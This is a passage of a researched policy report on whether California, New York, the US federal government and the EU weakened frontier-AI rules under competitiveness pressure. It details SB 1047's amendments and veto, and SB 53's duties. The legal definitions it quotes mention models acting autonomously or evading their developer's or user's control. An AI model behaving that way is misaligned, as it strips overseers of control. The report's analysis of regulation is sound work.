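# Do large markets weaken their frontier AI rules to stay competitive? California, New York, the US federal government and the EU, 2023–2026

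## How a large market's strict rules spread, and how to tell when they weaken

Frontier models are the most capable general AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since 2023 the European Union, California and New York have written laws that require the developers of these models to assess catastrophic risks and disclose how they manage them, while the US federal government has tried to override state AI laws. These jurisdictions are all large markets, and their rules can reach well beyond their borders because a company that must meet a strict standard for an important group of customers may find it simplest to meet it everywhere. A strict standard spreads this way only while the original rule stays strict. Opponents of the AI laws have repeatedly argued that strict rules will drive away firms, investment or products, or let a rival country take the lead. Several of the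 laws became less demanding in some respects, but it is harder to tell whether this competitiveness argument caused the changes than to show that someone made it.

### The California effect

The political scientist David Vogel described how strict rules spread in his 1995 book *Trading Up*, and called this the California effect. In an NPR interview (Ma and Woods, *The impact of California's environmental regulations ripples across the U.S*, 2022), he gave car emissions as the prime example. Los Angeles had terrible air, and California wanted to regulate cars more strictly than the federal government did. Others feared a patchwork of state rules. James Quigley, an assistant secretary in the federal health department, told senators in 1965 that if you made cars and faced a different rule in every state, you would "go out of your mind" (quoted in National Academies, *State and Federal Standards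 for Mobile-Source Emissions*, 2006).

Congress settled on a national standard with one exception. California may set stricter vehicle standards if the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) grants it a waiver. *Up in the Air* (Pilchen, Bunger and colleagues, 2025) traces this authority to the Air Quality Act of 1967. Since 1977, other states have been allowed to adopt California's standards instead of the federal ones, but not to write their own. A manufacturer therefore faces two standards at most. It cannot ignore California's buyers, and a second production line costs money, so it often sells the stricter car everywhere. California's early use of its authority is a major reason why catalytic converters are now standard equipment, according to Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026).

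Cars may be an unusually favorable case for the spread of a large market's strict rules. Perkins and Neumayer (2012), in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, found evidence consistent with the effect in developing countries' car exports. But Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, found that California had at best a minor influence on what other states' industries spent on pollution control overall.

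The waiver was also a weak point, because the federal government could refuse or revoke it. George W. Bush's EPA turned down California's first attempt to regulate greenhouse gases from cars in 2007, and Barack Obama's EPA reversed that refusal in 2009. In 2013 Obama's EPA granted a separate waiver, which let the state limit carbon emissions from tailpipes and make manufacturers sell a minimum number of electric cars. Donald Trump's EPA planned in 2018 to revoke that later waiver, as BloombergQuint reported in *Why California Goes Its Own Way on the Environment* (2018). In 2025 Congress used the Congressional Review Act against California's waivers. The Act lets simple majorities in both houses, with the president's signature, nullify a recent agency rule, as Ballotpedia's *California State Motor Vehicle and Engine Pollution Control Standards* explains. Trump signed three resolutions on 12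 June 2025. They targeted a phase-out of new petrol-car sales by 2035, a rising quota of zero-emission trucks, and tighter limits on nitrogen oxides from engines, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine in *California Attempts To Catch a "Waive"* (2025). California and ten other states sued. The campaign group Center for Biological Diversity, in *Trump Signs Illegal Attack on California's Clean Car Authority* (2025), pointed out that Congress's auditors and the Senate parliamentarian had concluded that a waiver is an order in an individual case, which the Act does not cover.

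The federal government had withdrawn the permission that California's strict standard depended on, so other states had also lost their basis for copying it. California's market was as large as before the vote, and its regulators had not softened anything. According to CCJ's *Trump signs resolutions to 'kill' California's emissions waivers*, eleven states had adopted the truck quota and ten the nitrogen-oxide limits. This spread was part of the complaint against California's rules. When the Senate voted, EPA (2025) welcomed a step toward "ending the EV mandate on all Americans".

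### Bradford's five conditions

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, extended Vogel's idea from American states to the world and called the result the Brussels effect. She distinguishes two forms. In the de facto form, companies apply EU rules outside the EU although local law doesn't require it. In the de jure form, other governments enact similar rules, often because companies that already comply lobby for them so that local competitors bear the same cost.

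Vogel's account rested mainly on market size and economies of scale. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) argued that these could not explain why only some large markets export their rules, and set out a fuller list of conditions. *The European Union in a globalised world* (Bradford, 2021) restated them as five. First, the jurisdiction needs a market so large that few global companies can afford to leave it. Second, it needs regulatory capacity, meaning institutions with the expertise to write rules and the power to enforce them. Third, it needs the political will to make the rules strict. Fourth, the rules must apply to something inelastic, meaning something that cannot easily move elsewhere, such as consumers rather than capital. Fifth, the company's product or conduct must be hard to divide between markets, whether for legal or technical reasons or because running two versions costs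 too much. A merger, for example, is legally hard to divide because two firms cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another.

The United States meets the first two conditions, with an enormous consumer market and capable agencies, but these have not been enough without the third. Bradford does not count it as a global regulator of the EU's kind, because since about 1990 it has mostly chosen not to write the strictest rules. In later work, Vogel argues that American risk regulation was stricter than the EU's from the 1960s to the 1990s and that the EU then overtook it, though some scholars dispute that history. The American market remained large, but the country's politics changed. Bradford likewise expected any limit on the EU's influence to come from within the EU.

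Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, put the last of the five conditions in a form that allows calculation. Suppose a company has already built a version of its product that complies with EU law. It will sell that version elsewhere too if

R(EU version) − V(EU version) > R(other version) − V(other version) − F − D

Here R is revenue outside the EU, and V is the compliance cost that grows with sales there. F is the fixed cost of making the other version comply with local rules, and D is the cost of maintaining two products. D is large when compliance means changing something early in development, which Siegmann and Anderljung call early forking, and small when compliance only requires a label. For example, a developer that tests a model for dangerous capabilities before release has tested it for every country, but it can show a notice only to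 European users.

The left side of the inequality is meaningful only if the two versions differ. Once the large market relaxes its rule to match those elsewhere, companies have no stricter standard to apply abroad. Siegmann and Anderljung add that the EU's rule needs to be the strictest on only some dimensions, so a law's reporting requirement can still spread after its audit requirement is removed.

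### The race to the bottom

Governments can also compete by lowering their standards one after another to attract or keep business, which is called a race to the bottom. The standard example is American company law. A US company may take its charter from any state, wherever its offices and customers are. That state collects a fee, and its law governs the relations between the company's managers and shareholders. New Jersey loosened its law in the late nineteenth century and drew many large companies. Delaware passed a similar law in 1899. When New Jersey tightened its rules in 1913, companies went to Delaware, which has dominated company chartering since.

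William Cary, a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued in 1974 that this contest had stripped shareholders of protection. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors pay less for shares in a badly governed company, which gives managers a reason to choose good law and states a reason to supply it. Even the textbook case is therefore disputed. On the wider theory, Bradford's 2014 article notes that businesses have not moved to pollution havens in large numbers and that capital has not fled higher company taxes on the scale critics of globalisation predicted, though some examples of the race remain.

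A company can move its charter to another state with paperwork and a shareholder vote, but it can't take the old state's customers with it. If an AI law applies to every developer that offers a model to a state's residents, a company gains nothing by moving its headquarters and can escape the law only by giving up those customers. If the law applies to laboratories and data centres in the state, the company can escape by relocating them. Critics of California's SB 1047, the frontier-model bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, often spoke of companies leaving the state without saying whether they meant relocating or giving up Californian customers. A legislator who expects companies to leave may weaken a rule even if none would have gone.

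### What Siegmann and Anderljung expected for AI

Siegmann and Anderljung wrote in August 2022, before the release of ChatGPT and about two years before the EU AI Act became law. They judged both forms of the Brussels effect likely for parts of the European Commission's first draft of the Act, from April 2021. They estimated that the EU accounted for at least 15% of the world AI market, and thought the multinational companies that dominate the industry would find it hard to leave the EU market.

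Siegmann and Anderljung expected the effect to be strongest for high-risk AI systems, the Act's category for AI in sensitive settings such as hiring or medical devices. The Commission thought these would make up 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market. Within that category, Siegmann and Anderljung singled out medical devices and software for managing workers, and expected little effect for credit scoring or government uses, where markets are national. Compliance costs also mattered. The Commission estimated the extra cost at 6–10% of investment in developing a high-risk system, and a study it had commissioned gave a figure as high as 17%. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, writing two months earlier, had expected the Act to have global impact but only a limited Brussels effect.

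Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast was less definite for frontier models. The Commission's draft contained no duties specific to what they called foundation models, general pre-trained systems on which others build products. They thought EU rules would likely influence some of these models outside the EU, depending on whether legislators added such duties and whether compliance required changes as early as pre-training. They also thought the US was unlikely to regulate more strictly than the EU, but that Californian AI law might influence federal law.

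Siegmann and Anderljung's predictions depended on their expectation that the EU regime would be especially stringent. They mostly did not examine how amendments might change its chances of spreading. Even if they were right about every mechanism, a later weakening of the Act could still have undone the spread they predicted.

### Seven points of stringency

Stringency is how much a rule demands. Dilution is a fall in stringency between an earlier and a later version, whatever the motive. Neither can be captured in a single number, because a law can demand more in one respect and less in another. Seven points cover most of what matters in a frontier-model law, and an invented example shows how they can change in different directions. In the example, a state enacts the first version below and amends it a year later. A safety framework is a developer's written account of how it assesses and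 limits catastrophic risks from its models. In a third-party audit, an outside body checks whether the developer follows the law or its own framework.

| Point | What it settles | First version | Amended version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Which developers and models the law reaches | Every developer of a model above 10^26 training operations | Only those that also earn over $1 billion a year | Looser |
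| Duties | What developers must do | Write a safety framework | Write one and follow it | Tighter |
| Disclosure | What they must reveal, and to whom | File the framework with the state | Publish it | Tighter |
| Outside checking | Who verifies their claims | Yearly third-party audit | No audit | Looser |
| Liability and penalties | What a breach costs | Fine of up to $2 million | Fine of up to $10 million | Tighter |
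| Start date | When the duties begin | January 2030 | January 2031 | Looser |
| Enforcing body | Who can act on a breach | Attorney general | New office with technical staff | Tighter, if the state funds it |

The amendment tightens the rules on four points and loosens them on three, so the bill's sponsor could call it a strengthening and its critics could call it a retreat. Counting the changes doesn't settle which description is right. A fine five times as large deters little if nobody outside the company can discover the breach, and the amendment has abolished the audit. But researchers and journalists can hold a company to a published framework, and the duty to follow the framework makes breaking it an offence. For a developer with revenue of $200 million, only the first row matters, because the law no longer applies to it.

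Whether a rule has weakened also depends on which earlier version it is compared with. Sponsors often put more into a bill than they expect to keep, so a cut between introduction and passage may be ordinary bargaining. A cut to a law already in force removes an existing requirement on developers.

The coverage row uses a compute threshold, the number of arithmetic operations in training above which a model falls under a law. For a standard model, engineers estimate this number as six times the model's parameters (its adjustable internal values) times its tokens (the word fragments in its training text). A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just over the 10^26 threshold that US state laws usually set. The EU presumes systemic risk, its term for the dangers of the most capable models, at 10^25, a tenth of that threshold. Legislators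 like the measure because a developer can calculate it before release, while capability is hard to define in a statute. However, compute is only a rough proxy for capability, and a law's reach can change without an amendment. Better methods let a smaller training run match an older, larger one, so a capable model may stay below the threshold, while growing budgets push more models above it.

### Four reasons for a weaker rule

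Comparing two texts can show that a rule became weaker on some point, but not why. There are at least four possible explanations.

Competitiveness is the motive for weakening rules that we would expect in a race to the bottom. In the EU, much of the debate is about the Digital Omnibus, a package the Commission proposed in late 2025 to amend several digital laws, including the AI Act. Verfassungsblog's *European AI FOMO* (2026) attributes the Commission's change of course largely to a fear of missing out on AI, and The Next Web's *Europe is dismantling its own rulebook to compete with America* traces the package's reasoning to Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. Officials' stated reasons are weak evidence by themselves, because competitiveness is a respectable reason to give. The evidence would be stronger if the cuts fell on the duties that cost companies most, if nothing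 replaced those duties, and if drafts or correspondence showed that legislators changed their position after a company threatened to withhold investment or a product.

Lawmakers may instead weaken a requirement to fix bad drafting. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act required the data behind high-risk systems to be "free of errors and complete", which Siegmann and Anderljung note is nearly impossible for any dataset. The draft's preamble used softer wording, and in early 2022 the French presidency of the EU Council proposed that data be free of errors "to the best extent possible". This wording lowered the requirement but kept its purpose. Microsoft, Google, Facebook and DeepMind had all objected to the clause, but their objections alone do not show that competitiveness drove the change. Correction is the better explanation when people who support the rule's aim identify the same fault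 and the new wording still serves that aim.

Sometimes a rule is sound but the means to apply it are not ready. EU product law relies on technical standards for how companies can comply and on national authorities for enforcement, and both take time to put in place. If this is the real reason for a change, the duties should stay the same and the start date should move only as far as the remaining work requires. A second postponement after the standards exist, or a cut to duties that never depended on them, would suggest another cause.

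The last possibility is pressure from another government. Bradford argued in 2014 that foreign governments had only a limited ability to restrain the EU with sanctions. The tariff disputes of 2025 cast some doubt on that. *Thrown under the omnibus*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, describes how EU representatives presented the omnibus to American counterparts on 24 November. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, dismissed it and tied relief from the 50% tariffs on European steel and aluminium to weaker EU laws on digital markets and online platforms. His demand did not concern the AI Act, and it came after the omnibus was proposed, so it cannot have caused the proposal. Earlier pressure could have, and ECFR sees the package as an attempt to appease Washington. A foreign demand to change a particular provision, followed by a concession on that provision,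 would be evidence for this explanation. Within the United States, the pressure can come from the federal government, because a state may soften its law if it fears preemption, the displacement of that law by a federal one.

Šitera and Eberle (2026), in *Deregulatory avant-garde?*, argue that the EU's smaller member states orchestrated the omnibus, which would mean the push came from inside the Union. *Is the Brussels Effect Fading?*, from another think tank, the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), cites both Europe's need for innovation and a "Washington Pull". The best way to separate these two causes is to look at provisions where they would lead to different outcomes. Most frontier developers are American, so lighter duties for the largest models would suit Washington and do little directly for European start-ups, while simpler paperwork for small European firms would help those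 firms and do little for Washington.

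## California's SB 1047: amended, passed and vetoed in 2024

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against mass-casualty attacks and comparable disasters. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024, and the Senate approved it 32–1 in May. Wiener amended it heavily in August, both houses passed the final text at the end of that month, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Over the summer, companies and members of Congress had warned that the bill would make California lose its lead in AI. Their letters can be compared with the bill's texts and Newsom's veto message to check how far this warning explains the amendments or the veto.

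### What the final bill required

The text that reached Newsom, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices. Wiener's first version had counted only computing power. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explains that the cost condition was added because computing gets cheaper, so smaller companies would eventually have crossed a threshold based on operations alone. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model, meaning it trained the model further on new data, would itself have counted as a developer if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

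The duties all concerned "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also covered damage on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, and other similarly serious harms. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

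Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build a way to shut it down fully, and write a safety and security protocol, the bill's term for a safety framework. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm, including harm from versions that others had modified, and when it would order a shutdown. It had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer was following it. The developer had to follow the protocol as written and publish a copy, redacting only to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information.

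More duties applied before a developer could release the model or use it in-house for anything beyond training, testing or legal compliance. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the bill prohibited releasing or using the model.

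From 1 January 2026, the bill would also have required each developer to hire a third-party auditor every year and publish a redacted audit report. A senior executive would have had to sign a yearly statement of compliance for the state attorney general. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (the internal values that training adjusts) or a model acting autonomously without a user's request. The bill would have protected employees from retaliation for taking concerns to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model.

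The existing Government Operations Agency would have updated the compute thresholds each year, written binding rules for auditors and issued safety guidance. A new Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve all of this before it took effect. Five of the board's nine seats were for people from the open-source community and the AI industry and for experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety. No member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

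For a first violation, the bill's largest fine would have been up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for any later violation. For a model with $100 million of training compute, the limits would have been $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could have sought these fines only from 2026, and only for violations that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that skipped its audit without endangering anyone would have owed no fine, but the attorney general could still have asked a court to make it comply.

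### The August amendments

Many of the August changes followed requests from Anthropic (2024), the San Francisco company that develops Claude. In a letter of 23 July, it offered to support the bill if Wiener accepted a long list of amendments. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that Wiener said the amended text took the company's concerns into account. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin, gives the sponsors' reason for each change. Calvin was policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that was one of the bill's sponsors.

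The earlier text of SB 1047 let the state seek large penalties from a company with inadequate precautions even if no harm had occurred. Anthropic objected that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own safety framework was less than a year old, and the company had found many ambiguities when it first applied the framework to a product launch. It wanted the law to hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes instead. The Nation (2024) reported that Wiener liked most of the company's proposals but was reluctant to give up enforcement before harm. The final text limited fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat.

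Brookings considers this the most significant amendment and thinks it made the bill much less protective. The amendment clearly loosened the bill, but the attorney general could still sue when no critical harm had happened or was imminent, contrary to what Brookings writes. The harm that triggered a fine could be far smaller than a critical harm, and a request for a court order required no harm at all. Anthropic (2024) complained about this remaining power to seek court orders in a second letter, sent to Newsom on 21 August. The power may have had little practical effect, since Calvin notes that California courts grant such orders only against acts that threaten irreparable injury. The final bill was even looser than Anthropic's proposal on one point. Anthropic would have kept enforcement before harm against developers that failed to write, publish or implement a protocol, whereas the final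 bill imposed no fine for that failure alone.

**"Reasonable assurance" became "reasonable care".** The bill originally required developers to have reasonable assurance that a model would not cause a catastrophe. Critics, including a group of Caltech researchers, said this meant proving that every possible use was safe, although the bill stated that it did not require full or even practical certainty. The amended bill instead required reasonable care, the ordinary standard of negligence law, which courts have applied for centuries. Brookings expected the new wording to make safety less rigorous and the law more certain, so the amendment both loosened and clarified the duty.

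An earlier version of the bill required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. In California, perjury requires a person to state something they know to be false, so an honest mistake would not have qualified. Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, nevertheless promoted the claim that programmers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. The amendment replaced the perjury penalty with the ordinary civil liability for false statements to a public agency. Brookings thought this might change little, because prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges and win even fewer convictions.

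The Frontier Model Division was to be a new state office that would receive developers' certifications and issue guidance. Anthropic feared that an office with a vague mandate and no experience of building frontier models would be unpredictable, and asked Wiener to drop it. He did, but he moved its main powers to the Government Operations Agency and enlarged the Board of Frontier Models from five members to nine. The change loosened the bill by removing a specialist enforcer, but the agency's rules would have bound auditors, whom the division could only have advised.

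The earlier text required developers to send their full protocols and audit reports to the Frontier Model Division. The amended bill dropped that office and instead required developers to publish redacted versions and show the originals to the attorney general on request. This made the bill stricter, and Anthropic itself had proposed that developers publish their protocols.

The smaller changes that Calvin and Brookings describe also went in both directions.

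| Provision | Change in August | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Nobody who spends under $10 million becomes a developer, and no agency can alter that | Narrower and clearer |
| Shutdown | The duty covers a model only while its developer controls it | Clearer |
| Test records | Developers record specific tests before release instead of before training | Looser |
| Pricing | Developers and cloud providers no longer need a uniform price schedule | Looser, with little bearing on catastrophic risk |
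| Auditors | The attorney general can seek fines for knowing misrepresentations | Tighter |
| Public information | The exemption covers only what an ordinary person could reasonably find | Tighter |

Anthropic described the amended bill as halfway between the original bill and its own version. Wiener had refused to extend the 72-hour reporting deadline to 15 days, to drop the checks on cloud customers, or to narrow the whistleblower protections as far as Anthropic wanted.

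Competitiveness was among the stated reasons for the amendments, which Calvin presented as a response to people who wanted to protect California's AI industry. It explains some of the amendments better than others. The changes to the perjury and shutdown provisions mostly addressed misreadings or unclear drafting and barely weakened the bill. The cut to penalties looks more like a concession, because the bill's sponsor made it reluctantly and Anthropic's proposals had disappointed safety groups. But Anthropic argued mainly that the science was immature and mentioned American competitiveness only briefly. As a company that the bill would have regulated, it had an interest in lighter enforcement whichever argument it used.

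### Warnings that companies would leave

In letters to legislators, Google wrote that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", and Meta that it would deter innovation in the state, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). More than 130 start-up founders warned in a letter with Y Combinator that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder investment and weaken American leadership in technology.

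Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat and her party's senior member on the US House science committee, made the most specific prediction. Her position made her opposition harder to dismiss as corporate self-interest. In a letter to Wiener on 7 August, she warned of "a real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or keep their models out of California (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She said this was not entirely speculative, because Meta had recently withheld advanced multimodal models (which handle images or sound as well as text) from Europe over its rules.

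A company would have gained little by incorporating outside California, because the final bill's definition of a developer did not mention where a company was incorporated or headquartered. The Meta example supports only the second scenario, withholding models, and it concerns one company's decision about one group of products.

Lofgren also wrote that the science of AI safety was in its infancy and that standard tests for dangerous capabilities did not exist. She said there was little evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties, while discrimination and misinformation were already doing harm. She objected that the bill made companies adhere to federal guidance that nobody had yet written, but the bill required developers only to consider such guidance. Anthropic had made a similar complaint in July but had described the duty correctly.

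A third argument against the bill concerned open-source models, which developers release for anyone to download and modify. Lofgren expected developers to stop releasing these models if they could be liable for what others did with them. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", the Washington Examiner reported in *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, told The Markup that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year. Three of the six best open models already came from China according to the ranking method he had helped devise, so Chinese developers had become competitive without the bill.

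Members of California's congressional delegation, led by Lofgren, then urged Newsom to veto the bill as written. They repeated that companies might leave or withhold models, according to Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed" and more harmful than helpful, Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024) reported. She later denied on KQED radio that her opposition was related to a possible race between Wiener and her daughter for Pelosi's seat.

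The August amendments did not persuade the bill's opponents. In a letter to the Assembly's speaker on 19 August, members of the delegation acknowledged that the bill had improved but still found substantial problems with its basic construction (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Two days later, OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, quoted Lofgren's prediction and added his own that "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs" would leave the state. He argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because a patchwork of state laws would hold the US back against China and because weapons risks were a matter for national security agencies.

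Business groups continued to oppose the bill as it went to the governor. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called it premature and said it duplicated federal work. Two technology trade associations, SIIA and CTA (2024), wrote that it would "inevitably lead innovators to consider doing business elsewhere". In a letter published in September by another association, CCIA (2024), a coalition said the bill would weaken California's competitive advantage. None of these statements included an estimate of the investment or jobs at stake.

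### Replies from supporters

Wiener disputed predictions that the bill would drive companies out of California. He told founders at Y Combinator that technology companies had said "everyone was going to leave California" over the state's 2018 privacy law, and it had not happened. His example shows that such warnings can be wrong, but the privacy law imposed different costs on different companies. Supporters answered the complaint about small businesses by saying that hardly any start-up would spend $100 million on training a model. Opponents replied that start-ups would still suffer indirectly if larger companies stopped giving models away.

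Wiener had no confidence that Congress would act. He replied to OpenAI that Kwon's letter did not criticise a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was slightly unfair, since Kwon had objected to giving the attorney general and the new board responsibility for weapons risks. But Kwon had not identified any test, report or audit that OpenAI could not carry out.

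In its second letter, dated the same day as OpenAI's, Anthropic considered much the same costs and came to a different conclusion. It now believed, though it was not certain, that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", and it expected the compliance burden to be feasible for companies like itself. It valued the requirement to be honest about safety protocols because nothing then prevented a company from misleading the public about its tests. Anthropic competed with OpenAI, was based in the same city and would have had the same duties under the bill, yet it evidently did not expect the bill to drive it out of California.

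Other supporters cared more about the risks than the economics. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers, backed the bill, as did Elon Musk. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told The Markup that the bill would have prevented or exposed a 2022 incident in which, by his account, Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India an early OpenAI model without approval. He did not think companies under commercial pressure could be trusted to follow their own procedures.

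### Newsom's veto message

At an AI symposium in May, Newsom said he wanted California to remain a leader and warned that too much regulation could put the state in "a perilous position". He also said the state had to take inventors such as Hinton seriously when they asked for regulation. In August his office said only that he would judge the bill on its merits.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill used size to decide which models to cover. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the largest ones, or more so, and that a law aimed only at the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He added that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system.

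The first half of this objection has a basis in the bill's text. From 2027, the Government Operations Agency could have changed the compute thresholds but not the $100 million condition, so a cheap and dangerous model would have stayed outside the law whatever the agency decided. The second half is weaker, because the bill's duties applied to training and releasing a model and concerned only critical harm. A model that can help design a weapon can do so even if most people use it to draft emails. The two halves also call for opposite changes, since the first implies covering more models and the second implies easing the duties on some large ones.

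Newsom's other main objection was that the bill lacked an empirical basis. He would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and he pointed to the work of the federal AI Safety Institute and his own agencies. He did not say which finding would have justified the bill or which of its duties the evidence contradicted. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called this objection "patently absurd". He also complained that the governor's office had not raised these points while there was still time to amend the bill.

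Newsom mentioned innovation mostly in passing in his veto message. He wrote that regulating by size might curtail "the very innovation that fuels advancement", and later wrote of protecting the public "without unnecessarily thwarting the promise of this technology". He opened by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but he treated this as a reason for a responsibility to regulate them. He did not write that companies would leave, that investment would fall or that China would catch up.

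Newsom also rejected the argument by OpenAI, the Chamber of Commerce and Lofgren that Washington should take the lead. He replied that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. His message is closest to Lofgren's argument about evidence. In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), she praised the veto because rules should rest on empirical data, and repeated that the matter belonged at the federal level.

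The lobbying record shows that Newsom heard the competitiveness argument many times, and his remarks in May show that he took it seriously. His veto message does not mention companies leaving, but the message is a public justification, so the prospect may still have influenced him. However, no letter or draft in this record shows him changing his position after a company threatened to leave, and the reasons he gave were mainly about the bill's design. The competitiveness argument is therefore a possible cause of the veto, but it has less direct support than the volume of letters might suggest. The veto also left Lofgren's prediction about SB 1047 untested.

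Newsom wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted", with severe consequences for bad actors. According to Anthropic's later account, he also assembled a working group of academics and industry experts to advise on next steps. The veto left developers' existing duties, including those under ordinary negligence law, unchanged. Several developers had also made voluntary safety commitments to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul, but California could not enforce them.

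## California's SB 53: what was kept, cut and added in 2025

In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked three experts to advise California on AI policy. They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Their group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, published its final report in June 2025. Scott Wiener drew on it for SB 53, a second frontier-model bill. SB 53 mainly requires developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

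SB 53 requires less than SB 1047 would have on most points. Part of the difference follows the working group's advice. But Wiener also cut the bill sharply in September 2025, after the group's report came out, and some of those cuts are hard to reconcile with the report.

### What the working group recommended

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) set out principles under the motto "trust but verify" and took no position on any bill. The group started from how little outsiders knew. A 2024 index had given major developers average transparency scores of 34% on training data, 31% on how they mitigate risks and 15% on the effects of their models once in use. The group recommended more public information on safety practices, security and pre-release testing. It also favoured protection for whistleblowers and a government system for reporting harmful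 incidents, with mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users.

On the "verify" half of the motto, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that transparency is often insufficient without some way to check what companies disclose. They called third-party risk assessment essential because developers cannot fully understand their own technology's risks and outsiders have no commercial stake in the result. They also described the case for a legal safe harbour for independent researchers, who can face bans or lawsuits under companies' terms of service. They did not say that the state should make every developer hire an auditor each year, as SB 1047 would have done.

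The report also briefly answers the competitiveness argument. It says companies already produce much of the relevant information for their own use, so publishing it should cost them little. It adds that seat belts, which carmakers had resisted, neither made American manufacturers less competitive than foreign ones nor made cars unaffordable. The report concedes that a government can contain car rules within its borders more easily than computing rules, so the comparison is only suggestive. The point about existing information is stronger, but it supports disclosure better than audits, which would cost extra.

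The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) reproduces a letter in which the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, lists what the bill took from the report: published safety frameworks, published test results, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The match is close, and the Act's opening findings reuse some of the report's sentences. However, one of those sentences omits third-party evaluations, which the report lists alongside whistleblower protections and public information sharing as key instruments of transparency. The Act also lacks a safe harbour for outside researchers.

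### The law in force since January 2026

The enacted law applies to any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

The law addresses catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

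A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides whether a model's capabilities are dangerous, what it does if they are, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects the model's weights. The law does not set a standard for any of these. The developer may also change its framework, and so lower its own standards, provided it publishes any material change within 30 days and gives a reason.

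Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new model, stating basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on it. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), normally every three months, a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models in-house, including models that the public cannot yet use.

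Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
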